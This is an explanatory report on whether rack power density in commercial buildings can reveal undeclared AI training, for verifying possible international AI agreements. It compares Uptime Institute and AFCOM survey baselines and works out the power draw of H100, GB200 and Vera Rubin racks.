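# Rack power density as a sign of AI training in commercial buildings

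## What rack power density is and why it might reveal AI training

Rack power density is the electrical power, in kilowatts (kW), that the equipment in one server rack draws. Engineers use it to size cables, batteries and cooling. It also interests people who study how to check compliance with AI agreements, because AI chips need far more power per rack than ordinary servers do. A high-power rack in a building with no declared AI work might therefore be a sign of secret AI training. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of operators put their most common rack below 10 kW, while one rack of Nvidia's AI chips can draw nearly 100 kW, according to *AI's Impact on Data Center Deployments and Operations* (Hjembo, 2026). A serious weakness of this sign is that companies now use the same racks to run finished AI models as well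 as to train new ones.

### Racks, data halls and the buildings around them

A rack is a steel cabinet, usually about two metres tall, that holds servers, storage and network switches. The industry measures its height in units of 1.75 inches. The traditional rack has 42 units, but many providers now support 48 or 52, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why Colocation Data Center Density Matters*. A 52-unit rack can hold nearly a quarter more equipment than a 42-unit one. Racks stand in rows in a data hall, also called white space, and share its power supply and cooling.

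A company or other organisation runs an enterprise data center for its own computing. A colocation site rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. The *Orientation Guide to Power Density and Load Determination*, from Germany's internet industry association eco, notes that a colocation operator has only limited influence over the machines in the racks. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run the largest sites, which are campuses of purpose-built halls. Some of these draw hundreds of megawatts.

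Enterprise data centers are the type most likely to be inside a building with another purpose. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, estimated from a 2012 survey that 97,000 American commercial buildings, about 2% of the total, had a data center. Most of these were separate spaces within a larger building, according to EIA's *Office buildings with data centers use significantly more electricity than other offices* (2016). More than half were in offices, and about 13,000 were in schools and universities. They averaged slightly more than 2,000 square feet, enough for about forty racks at the spacing in eco's guide. A more recent round of the survey, from 2018, found data center rooms most often in healthcare buildings and large offices, according to EIA's *Electricity use for commercial computing could surpass space cooling, ventilation*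 (2025).

Colocation sites more often fill a whole building, and cloud campuses nearly always do. American energy statistics, such as EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026), still class a standalone data center as a commercial building, so the term can cover a cloud company's hall as well as an ordinary office. Rack density matters most for enterprise rooms and colocation halls, because a campus that draws more than about 10 megawatts can be found on satellite images without a rack reading.

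The companies in the Uptime Institute's survey run about a tenth of their computing in server closets and IT rooms, which Donnellan and colleagues do not count as data centers. Published norms for rack density may fit these rooms poorly.

### Four numbers that go by the name of density

TeleGeography's *Data Centers 101*, a glossary from a telecoms research firm, defines rack density as the power that servers draw, in kilowatts per rack. It excludes cooling, so it understates how much a rack adds to a building's electricity use. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a cluster drawing 16 kW at the wall adds about 26 kW to the building's meter, because the air conditioning has to remove the heat.

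An older convention measures density in watts per square foot. APC, a maker of data center power equipment, criticises this measure in *Calculating space and power density requirements for data centris* because it doesn't specify which floor space and equipment are counted, or whether the figure is a peak, an average over the room or an average over time. Using kilowatts per rack resolves only the ambiguity about floor space. People use "density" for at least four quantities.

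- **Measured draw** is what meters on the rack's power supply show. It changes from minute to minute, so a reading needs a label: peak or average, and over what period.
- **Contracted power** is what a colocation tenant pays for. By eco's estimate the rent comes to around €12,000 per kilowatt over five years, yet tenants usually buy too much, and half the capacity often goes unused.
- **Nameplate maximum** is the sum of the manufacturers' ratings for everything in the rack. Planners often cannot work out real consumption from these ratings, which is why eco recommends experience from running systems instead.
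- **The design limit** is the power and cooling that the hall can supply per rack. Engineers fix it when they build the hall, which typically lasts more than 15 years, while the servers inside turn over every four to six. Cooling can set the limit. Air alone struggles to cool racks beyond roughly 20–30 kW, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026).

One rack shows how far these can drift apart. Suppose that a tenant rents a rack and fills it with two Nvidia servers, each with eight H100 chips, a type of AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia rates each server at 10.2 kW. In measurements that Parshall cites, one such server peaked at 8.48 kW during training, and the heaviest jobs averaged at most 76% of the rating. The tenant has contracted for 24 kW to leave room for growth, and the rack stands in a hall whose designers allowed 12 kW for each of 16 racks. (The lease is imaginary,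 and so is the hall, though eco's guide has one of the same size.)

| Version of density | Where the number comes from | Value for this rack |
|---|---|---|
| Design limit | 192 kW of supply for 16 racks | 12 kW |
| Measured draw | Meters on the rack | Up to 15.5 kW on average, 17 kW at peak |
| Nameplate maximum | Nvidia's rating for two servers | 20.4 kW |
| Contracted power | The tenant's lease | 24 kW |

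All of these numbers are correct. The rack can exceed the hall's 12 kW if enough cold air reaches it, because 12 kW is an average and the other 15 racks still have 168 kW to share, or 11.2 kW each. But confusing the numbers leads to errors. For example, an analyst who mistook the leased power for the actual draw would overstate this rack's power by about half. Only measured draw is evidence of what the machines are doing, because a lease, a label or a floor plan shows only what somebody expected or allowed for.

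Two figures are commonly used to summarize rack density across a facility. Modal density is the most common value among its racks, and peak density is the value for its densest rack. A hall with two hundred ordinary racks and one AI rack has a typical modal density but a high peak density, so an inspector looking for a small hidden cluster should ask about the peak. The Uptime Institute says high density starts at 30 kW per rack, and "dense rack" below means a rack at or above that level. Older thresholds were much lower. TechTarget reported that the trade association AFCOM once called any average above 16 kW per rack "extreme".

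### Training, inference and H100-equivalents

An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets or changes them. The chips run a batch of data through the model, calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the error, make those changes and repeat with the next batch. Training a large model takes weeks or months. In conventional training, all the chips work on a single version of the model and must exchange updates after every batch. According to Parshall, this is why developers like to put them in one building. Fine-tuning, a smaller round of training that adjusts an existing model, works the same way.

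Inference is running a trained model to produce answers, without changing its parameters. A bank that runs a chatbot for its staff on its own servers is doing inference, however many chips it owns.

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, commonly taken as 989 trillion operations per second, its speed in a number format often used in training. An inspector who doesn't know the hardware can't convert kilowatts into computing speed with much precision, because the power drawn per H100-equivalent changes with each generation. An H100 server draws about 1 kW per H100-equivalent when busy. Nvidia's later B200 server provides about 18 H100-equivalents and is rated at 14.3 kW, so it draws roughly 0.64 kW per H100-equivalent if it also runs at 80% of its rating. A reading of 30 kW could therefore mean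 about 29 H100-equivalents of the older chips or about 47 of the newer ones.

### Why anyone would look for undeclared training

Some researchers expect governments to want to limit the training of the most capable models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. If governments come to share that worry, they may agree on limits, and some of them may then see an advantage in cheating. Training is a natural target for such limits because the amount of computation used to train a model is a rough proxy for how dangerous it could be. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that checks would let China and the United States pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that the other side is keeping them. So far, such agreements are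 only proposals.

Parshall borrows two terms from arms control for what inspectors would need to establish about AI. Correctness means that the declared chips are doing what their owner declared, and completeness means that there are no undeclared chips elsewhere. Rack density mainly matters for completeness.

Other detection methods fail to find every site because smaller sites are harder to recognise from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the outward signs of a computing site fade as it shrinks. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site draws about 10 MW and its cooling plant looks too large for the building. At 1,000, its chillers resemble those of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and its load of about 100 kW does not stand out among those of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

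Rack power density can stay high even when a cluster uses little of a building's power. Those 100 H100-equivalents may be a small part of an office tower's electricity bill, but if their owner packs them as densely as AI chips usually are, they will fill three or four racks that each draw several times as much power as the racks around them. This is the best reason to take density seriously. However, someone has to measure it inside the building or infer it from outside. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than rely on finding secret data centers. On that view, density is a fallback for finding chips whose location is already unknown.

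### From a kilowatt reading to a violation

The argument from density is a chain of three inferences:

1. A high reading means that the rack holds AI chips.
2. AI chips mean that someone is training a model.
3. Undeclared training means that someone has broken a rule.

High rack power density can point to AI chips because they draw a lot of power in a small space. A single H100 is rated at 700 watts, and designers pack such chips tightly because the fastest links between them work only over short distances. Few ordinary servers come near that density, but some do, as do scientific supercomputers. In the Uptime Institute's survey, operators named business software such as databases far more often than AI as the driver of their densest racks, although scientific computing and AI training took the lead above 50 kW. The inference also fails if the density figure came from a lease or a building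 plan, since a landlord may have wired a hall for AI tenants who never arrived.

The step from AI chips to training is weaker, because inference runs on the same hardware and large inference clusters raise rack density just as training clusters do. As inference spreads, density alone becomes weaker evidence of training. Hjembo notes that training can go wherever there is power and space, while inference that has to respond quickly needs to be near its users. If the operator is honest, a dense rack in a city-centre building is therefore if anything more likely to be used for inference than for training. The two do differ in how their power use rises and falls over time, which a single figure in kilowatts doesn't show. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated power traces to test whether an outside observer could tell them apart.

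Proof that a rack is training a model would not by itself show a violation. Today, a company that fine-tunes a model in its own server room usually has nobody to declare it to. Under a future agreement, whether the training broke the rules would depend largely on the limits set. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish thresholds above which training would be banned from lower ones above which it would only need a licence or monitoring. The strictest proposal they list would monitor training runs above 10²² total operations and ban those above 10²⁴. A 30 kW rack of H100s, working at 40% of its top speed, would pass the monitoring threshold in about ten days but would take almost three years to reach the ban. Its power density could be the same in both cases, because density indicates how fast the rack can compute, while the limits apply to the total operations in a training run.

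Inferring AI training from rack power density takes three steps. If each step had an 80% chance of being right, given that the previous ones were right, the conclusion would be right only about half the time. Even 80% is generous for the step from the presence of AI chips to their use for training.

An inspector could also miss training that runs at low rack power density. The imaginary tenant's two servers hold 16 H100s, the number at which one draft treaty would start to require registration. Together in one rack, they average at most 15.5 kW, about half the level that counts as dense. Split between two racks, they would draw less than 8 kW per rack, which would not stand out in most data halls.

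## Finding the normal density of a commercial data hall

A rack that draws 8 kW blends in only where the racks around it draw about as much. An inspector therefore needs to know what density to expect in a particular building if nobody there is training AI. The best public evidence comes from the Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers and every spring surveys the people who run them.

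### What operators reported in 2026

The latest survey, reported in Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), ran from March 17 to May 1, 2026, and received responses from 1,635 people in the industry. The density figures come only from the 801 respondents who own or operate data centers. Of these, 53% ran enterprise data centers, 21% were colocation providers, and 6% sold cloud services, hosting or online software.

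The institute asked respondents for the "most common (modal average) server rack density deployed" in their data center. The table shows the answers from 679 people in 2026 and 710 in 2025.

| Most common rack density | Share of facilities, 2025 | Share of facilities, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 kW | 16% | 14% |
| 4–5 kW | 30% | 28% |
| 6–7 kW | 18% | 16% |
| 8–9 kW | 10% | 11% |
| 10–14 kW | 14% | 14% |
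| 15–19 kW | 5% | 6% |
| 20–29 kW | 4% | 5% |
| 30–39 kW | 1% | 2% |
| 40–49 kW | 1% | 1% |
| 50 kW or more | 2% | 3% |

The most common band for a typical rack in 2026 was 4–5 kW, with 28% of facilities. The median was in the 6–7 kW band, since 42% of facilities had a typical rack below 6 kW and 58% had one below 8 kW. About 20 facilities, or 3% of the sample, had a typical rack of 50 kW or more.

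Each respondent described one facility, so a room with thirty racks has the same weight as a campus with thousands. This weighting suits someone who inspects buildings one at a time, but it doesn't give the density of the average rack worldwide. The largest cloud and internet companies held 37% of the world's data center capacity in 2023, in fewer than a thousand large facilities, according to a Synergy Research Group estimate in Data Center Frontier's *New Research Reveals Persistent Array of Data Center Industry Challenges* (2023). A survey that weighted facilities by their power would probably find a much higher average density.

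It is also unclear which measure of density respondents reported. Donnellan and colleagues define density as the power IT equipment draws, but they also call 4–5 kW the average "design density". If some respondents gave nameplate ratings or design limits instead of measured draw, the survey probably overstates density. Many halls have spare power capacity. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues found in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2024* (2024) that one data center in four typically used less than 40% of its backup power system's capacity.

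### Why the mean makes a poor baseline

The institute also publishes the mean of the facilities' modal densities. In the 2026 survey, it is just over 11 kW, or 7.8 kW without the facilities whose typical rack is 30 kW or more. Those dense facilities make up about 6% of the sample in the table, or roughly 40 respondents.

These figures are enough to work out how dense the few must be. Call their average *x*:

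0.94 × 7.8 + 0.06 × *x* = 11

7.3 + 0.06 × *x* = 11

*x* ≈ 61 kW

The 61 kW average is sensitive to rounding. If the true share of dense facilities were 5%, they would have to average about 72 kW, and if it were 7%, about 54 kW. But 61 kW fits the rest of the table. About half of the dense facilities are in the two bands from 30 to 49 kW, so the other half, at 50 kW or more, would have to average about 84 kW, which is not far below the nearly 100 kW for one rack of Nvidia's AI chips.

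So 11 kW is an average of two very different groups, and it describes neither of them well. It is higher than the typical density of at least 69% of facilities. If an inspector finds a 15 kW rack in a hall where most racks draw 5 kW, that rack is at three times the hall's normal density but only about a third above the 11 kW average.

The mean also overstates how quickly ordinary buildings are changing. It rose by about 2 kW between 2025 and 2026, but without the dense facilities it rose by only 0.3 kW, from 7.5 to 7.8 kW. The number of dense facilities in the sample grew from about 28 to about 41, based on the table's rounded shares. Nearly all of the increase in the mean came from these dozen or so additional facilities and higher densities at the dense sites.

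### How the baseline has moved since 2023

Ordinary facilities are nevertheless getting denser. The 2023 and 2024 surveys used wider bands than the later ones (4–6 kW and 7–9 kW), so only the share below 10 kW can be compared across all four years.

| Survey year | Typical rack below 10 kW | Mean of typical densities | Mean without facilities at 30 kW or more | No rack at 30 kW or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
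| 2023 | 79% | – | – | 86% |
| 2024 | 81% | 8.3 kW | 6.8 kW | 83% |
| 2025 | 74% | 9 kW | 7.5 kW | 82% |
| 2026 | 69% | 11 kW | 7.8 kW | 76% |

*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) gives the two means for 2024. A year earlier, Donnellan and colleagues published slightly different means of 8 kW for the whole sample and 7.1 kW without the 11 sites above 50 kW. Average density probably did not rise sharply from 2023 to 2024, although Data Center Frontier reported an average below 6 kW for 2023. Taking each 2023 band at its midpoint gives a mean of about 8 kW, so the lower figure may be a median or the result of some other calculation.

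The last column covers peak density. The share of facilities with at least one dense rack barely changed between 2024 and 2025, then jumped to 24% in 2026. According to the Uptime Institute, 13% of facilities have a rack at 50 kW or more, up from 10% a year earlier. The share with no rack at 10 kW or above fell from 41% in 2023 to 25% in 2026.

Much of this drift would continue without any AI. According to Donnellan and colleagues, a well-equipped mainstream server can now draw about 1 kW when busy, so about ten of them bring a rack to 10 kW. In the 2026 edition, Donnellan and colleagues expect most new racks of ordinary servers to settle at around 10 kW, because operators tend to install servers in groups of 16, 24 or 32 to match the ports on a network switch. An inspector who still uses a 2020 baseline would find a routine server replacement suspicious.

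Uptime Institute doesn't survey the same facilities each year, so part of any change may come from who answered. Colocation providers fell from 29% of respondents in its *Data Center Density and Public Cloud Survey Results* (2025) to 21% in 2026, while enterprise operators rose from 46% to 53%. Density has been rising faster in colocation, so this shift probably held the 2026 figures down a little. The share of sampled sites with at least 30 megawatts of capacity doubled from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2026, which may have pushed the figures up.

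### Why AFCOM's average is so much higher

The trade association AFCOM runs its own annual survey, and its recent averages look nothing like the Uptime Institute's. The early ones did. Data Center Frontier's *Rack Density Keeps Rising at Enterprise Data Centers* lists 7.2 kW for 2018, 7.3 kW for 2019 and 8.2 kW for 2020. Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* (2026), a blog post from a supplier of data center cooling products, continues the series:

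| AFCOM report | Average rack density |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 kW |
| 2023 | 8.5 kW |
| 2024 | 12 kW |
| 2025 | 16 kW |
| 2026 | 27 kW |

A rack of AI servers would hardly stand out to anyone who took 27 kW as normal. That figure is about two and a half times the Uptime Institute's mean for the same year and more than five times its most common band. Timing can't explain the gap. Informa Connect, the events division of the company that produces AFCOM's annual conference, advertised a November 14 deadline for AFCOM's 2026 survey, so AFCOM's answers are several months older than the Uptime Institute's.

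In *The Data Center Density Dilemma*, an article for AFCOM, Kleyman (2026) writes that "average rack density has now climbed to 27 kW per rack". He doesn't specify whether respondents averaged over all their racks, gave their most common density or described their newest equipment. AFCOM publishes its *State of the Data Center 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) openly, but only members can read the full report.

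AFCOM's respondents may have given a mean where the Uptime Institute's gave a mode. A data center with 200 racks at 5 kW and 60 AI racks at 100 kW, for example, would have a modal density of 5 kW but a mean of 27 kW. The AFCOM survey showed a milder version of this skew in 2020, when the largest group of respondents reported 4–6 kW per rack but 27% reported an average of at least 11 kW.

If AFCOM's respondents did name their most common density, they must work in very different facilities from the Uptime Institute's respondents. With the averages calculated above (7.8 kW for ordinary facilities and 61 kW for dense ones), about 36% of AFCOM's sample would have to come from dense facilities to produce a mean of 27 kW. The share in the Uptime Institute's sample is 6%.

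The two surveys recruit differently. The Uptime Institute analyses operators separately from vendors and consultants. AFCOM's *Ninth Annual State of the Data Center Industry Report* lists builders, designers and vendors among its members, as well as operators. The 2026 invitation offered a $10 gift card to the first 100 people to respond. Upsite argues that AFCOM's members mostly run traditional data centers, which would make 27 kW a realistic figure for the typical facility. AFCOM's published size figures make this hard to accept. In 2020, respondents averaged about 6,000 square feet of data center space. At the spacing in eco's guide, that space would hold about 120 racks, which would draw roughly 1 megawatt at that year's average density. In 2025, respondents estimated their mean facility size at 32 megawatts. Either different kinds of people now answer the survey or a few very large sites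 dominate the averages. The series is therefore poor evidence of how any one kind of building has changed.

Some answers may also describe plans. AFCOM announced in 2025 that 64% of respondents were "actively deploying AI-capable solutions". A year later, Kleyman compared the 74% who "plan to deploy" AI-capable infrastructure with that same 64%. If respondents treated density as loosely, some of them may have reported what a new hall will hold. New space certainly runs ahead of dense racks in the Uptime Institute results, where 52% of facilities had built or upgraded space for high-density equipment in the previous 12 months, although only 24% had any rack at 30 kW or more. (Some of them may call 15 or 20 kW high density.)

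AFCOM's respondents may instead have had their densest racks in mind. The Uptime Institute's figures for *peak* density allow a rough test. If we assume a peak of 6 kW for facilities in the band below 10 kW, 80 kW for those in the band of 50 kW or more, and the midpoint of each band in between, the mean peak in 2026 is about 25 kW, close to AFCOM's 27 kW. But the same calculation for 2025 gives about 22 kW, well above AFCOM's 16 kW for that year, so the 2026 match may be a coincidence.

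We can't tell from the published material which explanation is right, and several may be true at once. The Uptime Institute's distribution is a much better baseline for an inspector than AFCOM's series, because its question and sample are public and it shows how facilities vary around the average. AFCOM's series is more useful as a sign that people in the industry are buying, or expect to buy, much denser equipment.

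### Colocation, region, age and size

Colocation companies publish little about their average rack. *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025), a blog post by Equinix, one of the largest such companies, describes 5–10 kW per rack as standard until a few years ago and reports that the company now commonly sees densities "as high as 100 kW". The 100 kW figure is a maximum, and it comes from a company that wants to attract AI customers. Equinix's chief executive told investors in July 2026 that the density of its deals was rising (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026), but new contracts can be very dense while most existing racks stay as they were.

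Survey evidence supports a more modest difference between colocation and enterprise sites. Donnellan and colleagues found that, in 2024, 43% of colocation providers reported a rapid increase in their typical density over three years, compared with 23% of enterprise operators. Yet racks of around 7 kW were common in both. Official statistics are less helpful because they tend to describe whole sites. Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, collects data on nearly 160 colocation and shared-hosting sites. Its *Pour un numérique soutenable* (2026) gives an average of 20 megawatts for those that opened in 2024, but an inspector can't tell from a site's total power how many racks share it.

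A hall's age probably matters more than the type of owner. More than a quarter of the Uptime Institute's respondents (27%) work in data centers over 15 years old, whose designers planned for racks that drew less power. Equinix warns investors that high-density equipment may prevent it from filling the space in its older data centers. The small hall in the earlier example has 192 kW for 16 racks. Three racks at 60 kW would use 180 kW and leave less than 1 kW for each of the other 13 positions, even if the cooling could handle the load. In an old hall, a row of empty floor beside a few full racks can therefore be a sign of high density.

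But a building's age is only a rough guide to the age of its servers. A third of operators replace their servers at least every three years, while 18% wait six years or more. An old hall with new servers could have typical racks near 10 kW, and a newer hall with old servers could have racks at half that.

Rack density differs by region, but the evidence is thin. Donnellan and colleagues report that the move to higher densities in 2025 was most marked in North America and the Asia-Pacific region. Even there, facilities with typical racks below 4 kW remained common except in China, so a hall of very light racks would be more unusual in China than elsewhere. But only 9% of the survey's respondents, about 70 people, are in China. The effect of region is also hard to separate from that of age, since Uptime Institute (2025) found the newest data centers in Asia-Pacific and in the Middle East and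 Africa.

The evidence on facility size is indirect. Daniel Bizo, a research director at the Uptime Institute, argued that AI training clusters end up in "relatively few sites" and that dense racks elsewhere are "oddities", according to FOSS Force's *Why AI Isn’t Gobbling Data Center Resources the Way People Think* (2024). Dense racks are less unusual in the 2026 figures, but most facilities still have none. Donnellan and colleagues invite requests for data by region, sector and size, so an inspector with time to prepare should ask for the breakdown that fits the building.

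### Choosing a baseline for a particular building

The old rule of thumb of 5 to 10 kW per rack still describes the middle of the market. Typical rack density is 4 to 9 kW in 55% of facilities, lower in 14%, and 10 kW or more in 31%. With nearly a third of facilities at or above 10 kW, that figure no longer works as an upper limit for a normal facility. It never worked well as a limit for a single rack, because even in 2023 most facilities had at least one rack at or above 10 kW.

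If an inspector can read the meters on twenty neighbouring racks in the building, the most common value is a better baseline than any survey figure. Until then, surveys can give a rough idea of what density to expect. The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above, because no survey has measured these categories separately.

| Building | Typical rack to expect | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
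| Server room in an office, school or hospital | 2–7 kW | Published surveys cover these rooms poorly, so give more weight to neighbouring racks |
| Older enterprise data center | 4–9 kW | Check when the operator last replaced the servers |
| Enterprise data center with recent servers | 8–15 kW | Don't treat 10 kW as a warning sign |
| Colocation hall with many tenants | 4–15 kW | Compare racks within each tenant's space as well as across the hall |
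| New high-density hall or cloud campus | No useful general figure | Use the hall's design limit and the operator's own records |

These ranges will go out of date. The share of facilities with a typical rack below 10 kW fell by 12 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, so an inspector should use the latest survey and note its year beside any comparison.

How unusual a rack looks depends on the hall it is compared with. The imaginary tenant's rack from the previous section, with its two H100 servers, draws up to 15.5 kW on average. That is up to about three times as much as its neighbours in an older enterprise hall of 5 kW racks, but it could be only slightly above the usual range in a hall with new servers. Even as the densest rack in either building, it would not be remarkable, because 36% of all facilities in the 2026 survey have a peak density between 10 and 19 kW.

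## Working out what an AI rack draws

The hypothetical tenant's rack looks ordinary because it holds only two servers. A full rack of the same machines draws about twice as much power, and a rack of Nvidia's newer chips draws several times as much as that. An analyst can check these figures by starting with the power draw of one chip and adding everything else the rack needs.

### From one chip to a rack of H100 servers

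Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW. The H100s use up to 700 watts each, or 5.6 kW in total. The other 4.6 kW goes to two ordinary processors, 32 memory modules, four switch chips, ten network cards, ten drives, the fans and losses in the power supplies. A set of exam notes, *2.3 Power and Cooling Requirements*, wrongly attributes the full 10.2 kW to the AI chips, so a reader who then added the other parts would count them twice.

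Adding up the labels on the power supplies can also overstate a server's draw. Each server has six 3.3 kW supplies, which total 19.8 kW, but it needs only four to run and the other two are spares.

A rack typically holds four servers, according to Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications*, a page of its data center design guide. At 10.2 kW each, four servers total 40.8 kW, which is the source of the common figure of 40 kW for an H100 rack. Actual draw is lower. If each server draws as much power as those in the measurements Parshall cites, the rack will peak at about 34 kW and average at most 31 kW on the heaviest jobs. A full rack of H100 servers therefore only just counts as dense.

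### The 72-chip GB200 rack

Nvidia sells its GB200 NVL72 as a complete rack rather than separate servers. The rack contains 18 compute trays, each with four AI chips and two CPUs, plus nine trays of switches that connect the chips.

Hjembo gives 1.2 kW for each AI chip and 2.7 kW for a "superchip", which combines two AI chips with one processor, leaving about 0.3 kW for the processor. The rack has 36 superchips, and the calculation is as follows.

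| Part of the rack | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 × 1.2 kW | 86.4 kW |
| Processors | 36 × 0.3 kW | 10.8 kW |
| Switches, network cards, storage, fans and losses | What remains of the total | 23–35 kW |
| Whole rack | Manufacturers' figures | 120–132 kW |

Hjembo's figure of 97.2 kW for the rack is exactly 36 times 2.7 kW. It leaves out the switches and everything else in the third row, so "nearly 100 kW" is too low for a complete rack.

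The manufacturers' figures differ by about a tenth. Nvidia's *Hardware*, a page of the rack's documentation, gives approximately 120 kW. HPE, which sells its own version, and Supermicro's *SuperServer SRS-GB200-NVL72* both give 132 kW. The higher figure probably comes from the capacity of the power supply. The rack has eight 33 kW power shelves, half of them for backup, so the other four can deliver 4 × 33 = 132 kW. That makes it a sensible figure for planning, but 120 kW is a better guess at what a busy rack draws. The GB300, a later version with faster chips, operates at about 132–140 kW, according to ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*.

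Dividing an installation's total power by its number of racks gives another figure. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* sets aside 1.2 megawatts for a group of eight GB200 racks, or 150 kW per rack. This includes power for shared network switches, storage and management servers.

### Why designers pack the chips so tightly

A large AI model doesn't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 25 of them, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results and for the data that guide each change to the parameters. The chips therefore split the model between them. Each one computes part of a result and must exchange it with the others before the next step can begin, so slow links leave expensive chips idle.

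These exchanges use two kinds of network. The scale-up network joins the chips within one server or rack, and the slower scale-out network joins servers or racks into a cluster. In a GB200 rack, each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with its neighbours over the scale-up network. Each chip also has one 400-gigabit connection to the scale-out network, which carries about 0.1 terabytes per second counting both directions, so the scale-up link is about 18 times faster.

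That speed depends on short distances. The GB200's scale-up links run through passive copper cables, which have no amplifiers. At these speeds, the signal becomes too weak to read within a few metres, so the chips have to sit in the same cabinet or very close to it. Optical fibre reaches much further but needs a converter at each end, and tens of thousands of converters add cost, power use and points of failure.

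As a result, 72 chips can behave much like one very large chip. HPE describes the rack as a single shared-memory space, where each chip can use data held in the others' memory. Together the chips have about 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough to hold six copies of the trillion-parameter model's parameters.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system instead spreads 384 chips across 16 racks and links them with optical fibre. Outside estimates of its power draw are roughly 560 kW, or only 35 kW per rack. High density is therefore a design choice that saves power and money, and a company that can't buy the best chips, or has plenty of electricity, may choose a lower density.

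### Where air cooling stops working

Nearly all the electricity a rack draws turns into heat. An H100 server needs 1,105 cubic feet of air per minute, about half a cubic metre per second, with its fans at 80%. If the server is drawing 10.2 kW, air moving at this rate leaves it about 16°C hotter than it entered. Nvidia allows inlet air of up to 30°C, so the exhaust could reach about 46°C.

Nvidia advises against putting more than four servers in a rack "due to thermodynamic considerations", even though more would fit. Each server is eight units tall, so a 42-unit rack has room for five and a 48-unit rack for six. The four-server limit puts the practical maximum for an air-cooled rack at roughly 40 kW in a hall designed for that load. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* gives a range of 20–30 kW, which is more realistic for an ordinary hall, where hot exhaust air is more likely to mix with the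 cold supply.

Stronger fans don't solve the problem. By a rough calculation, a GB200 rack would need about 6 cubic metres of air per second to remove 120 kW with the same 16°C rise. Its compute and switch trays cover an opening about 1.2 metres high and half a metre wide, so the air would have to enter at nearly 40 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for four H100 servers. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of air speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times as much power.

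Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for each degree it warms. In HPE's version of the GB200 rack, liquid removes 115 kW of heat and air removes the other 17 kW, which is no more than a fairly full rack of ordinary servers produces. If the liquid is mostly water and warms by 10°C, a flow of less than three litres per second is enough. The liquid flows through metal plates attached to the AI chips and processors, while fans cool the network cards and drives.

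A reading far above 40 kW is therefore good evidence of liquid cooling in the rack or on its rear door. It doesn't prove that the building has water pipes running to the rack, because Supermicro offers a "sidecar" that moves heat from the liquid into the room's air. With one, an owner can install a liquid-cooled rack in an air-cooled hall, although the hall's air conditioning must still remove all the heat.

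### The Vera Rubin generation

Nvidia's newest rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 AI chips but draws far more power. Supermicro had begun shipping it by late September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). The rack is the first Nvidia system cooled entirely by liquid, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge*.

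The power an Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 rack draws depends on a setting the owner chooses. Nvidia gives 227 kW for the highest setting, MaxP, and describes a second setting, MaxQ, that limits each chip's power to get the most work per watt. Hashrate Index puts MaxQ at about 190 kW. Server makers plan for similar amounts. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* includes cooling for 227 kW per rack, and GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for up to 240 kW.

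All of these are planning figures. Nvidia defines the 227 kW as a level for designing power and cooling and "not a prediction of observed workload power". Its plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips, or 180 kW per 72-chip rack, even with the site's cooling and networks included. Many racks at such a site would have to run well below their maximum. Supermicro, by contrast, allows 5 megawatts for 1,152 chips, or about 312 kW per rack. An analyst who estimated rack density from a site's total power could therefore get a figure that is much too high or much too low.

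Nvidia also sells Rubin chips in eight-chip servers that fit standard racks. Its *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for these servers puts eight in a rack that draws about 225 kW, or about 28 kW per server. That is almost three times the rating of an H100 server. A single server is nearly enough to make a rack dense, which makes it harder to avoid notice by spreading servers across many racks.

### Current and announced racks

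Other companies now design AI systems as whole racks too. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) names AMD's Helios, Amazon's Trainium 3 system and Google's TPU racks as competitors, and notes that Google was working at this scale before the GB200. Power figures for these racks are less settled than those for Nvidia's. Google puts a full system of 9,216 Ironwood chips, its seventh TPU generation, at nearly 10 megawatts, or about 70 kW per rack of 64 chips.

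| Rack | AI chips | Power per rack | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, four H100 servers | 32 | 41 kW | Shipped |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 120–132 kW | Shipped |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 132–140 kW | Shipped |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 190–240 kW, depending on the setting | Shipped |
| Nvidia, eight Rubin servers | 64 | 225 kW | Announced |
| Nvidia Kyber, for Rubin Ultra chips | At least 144 in the announced designs | Up to 600 kW | Announced |
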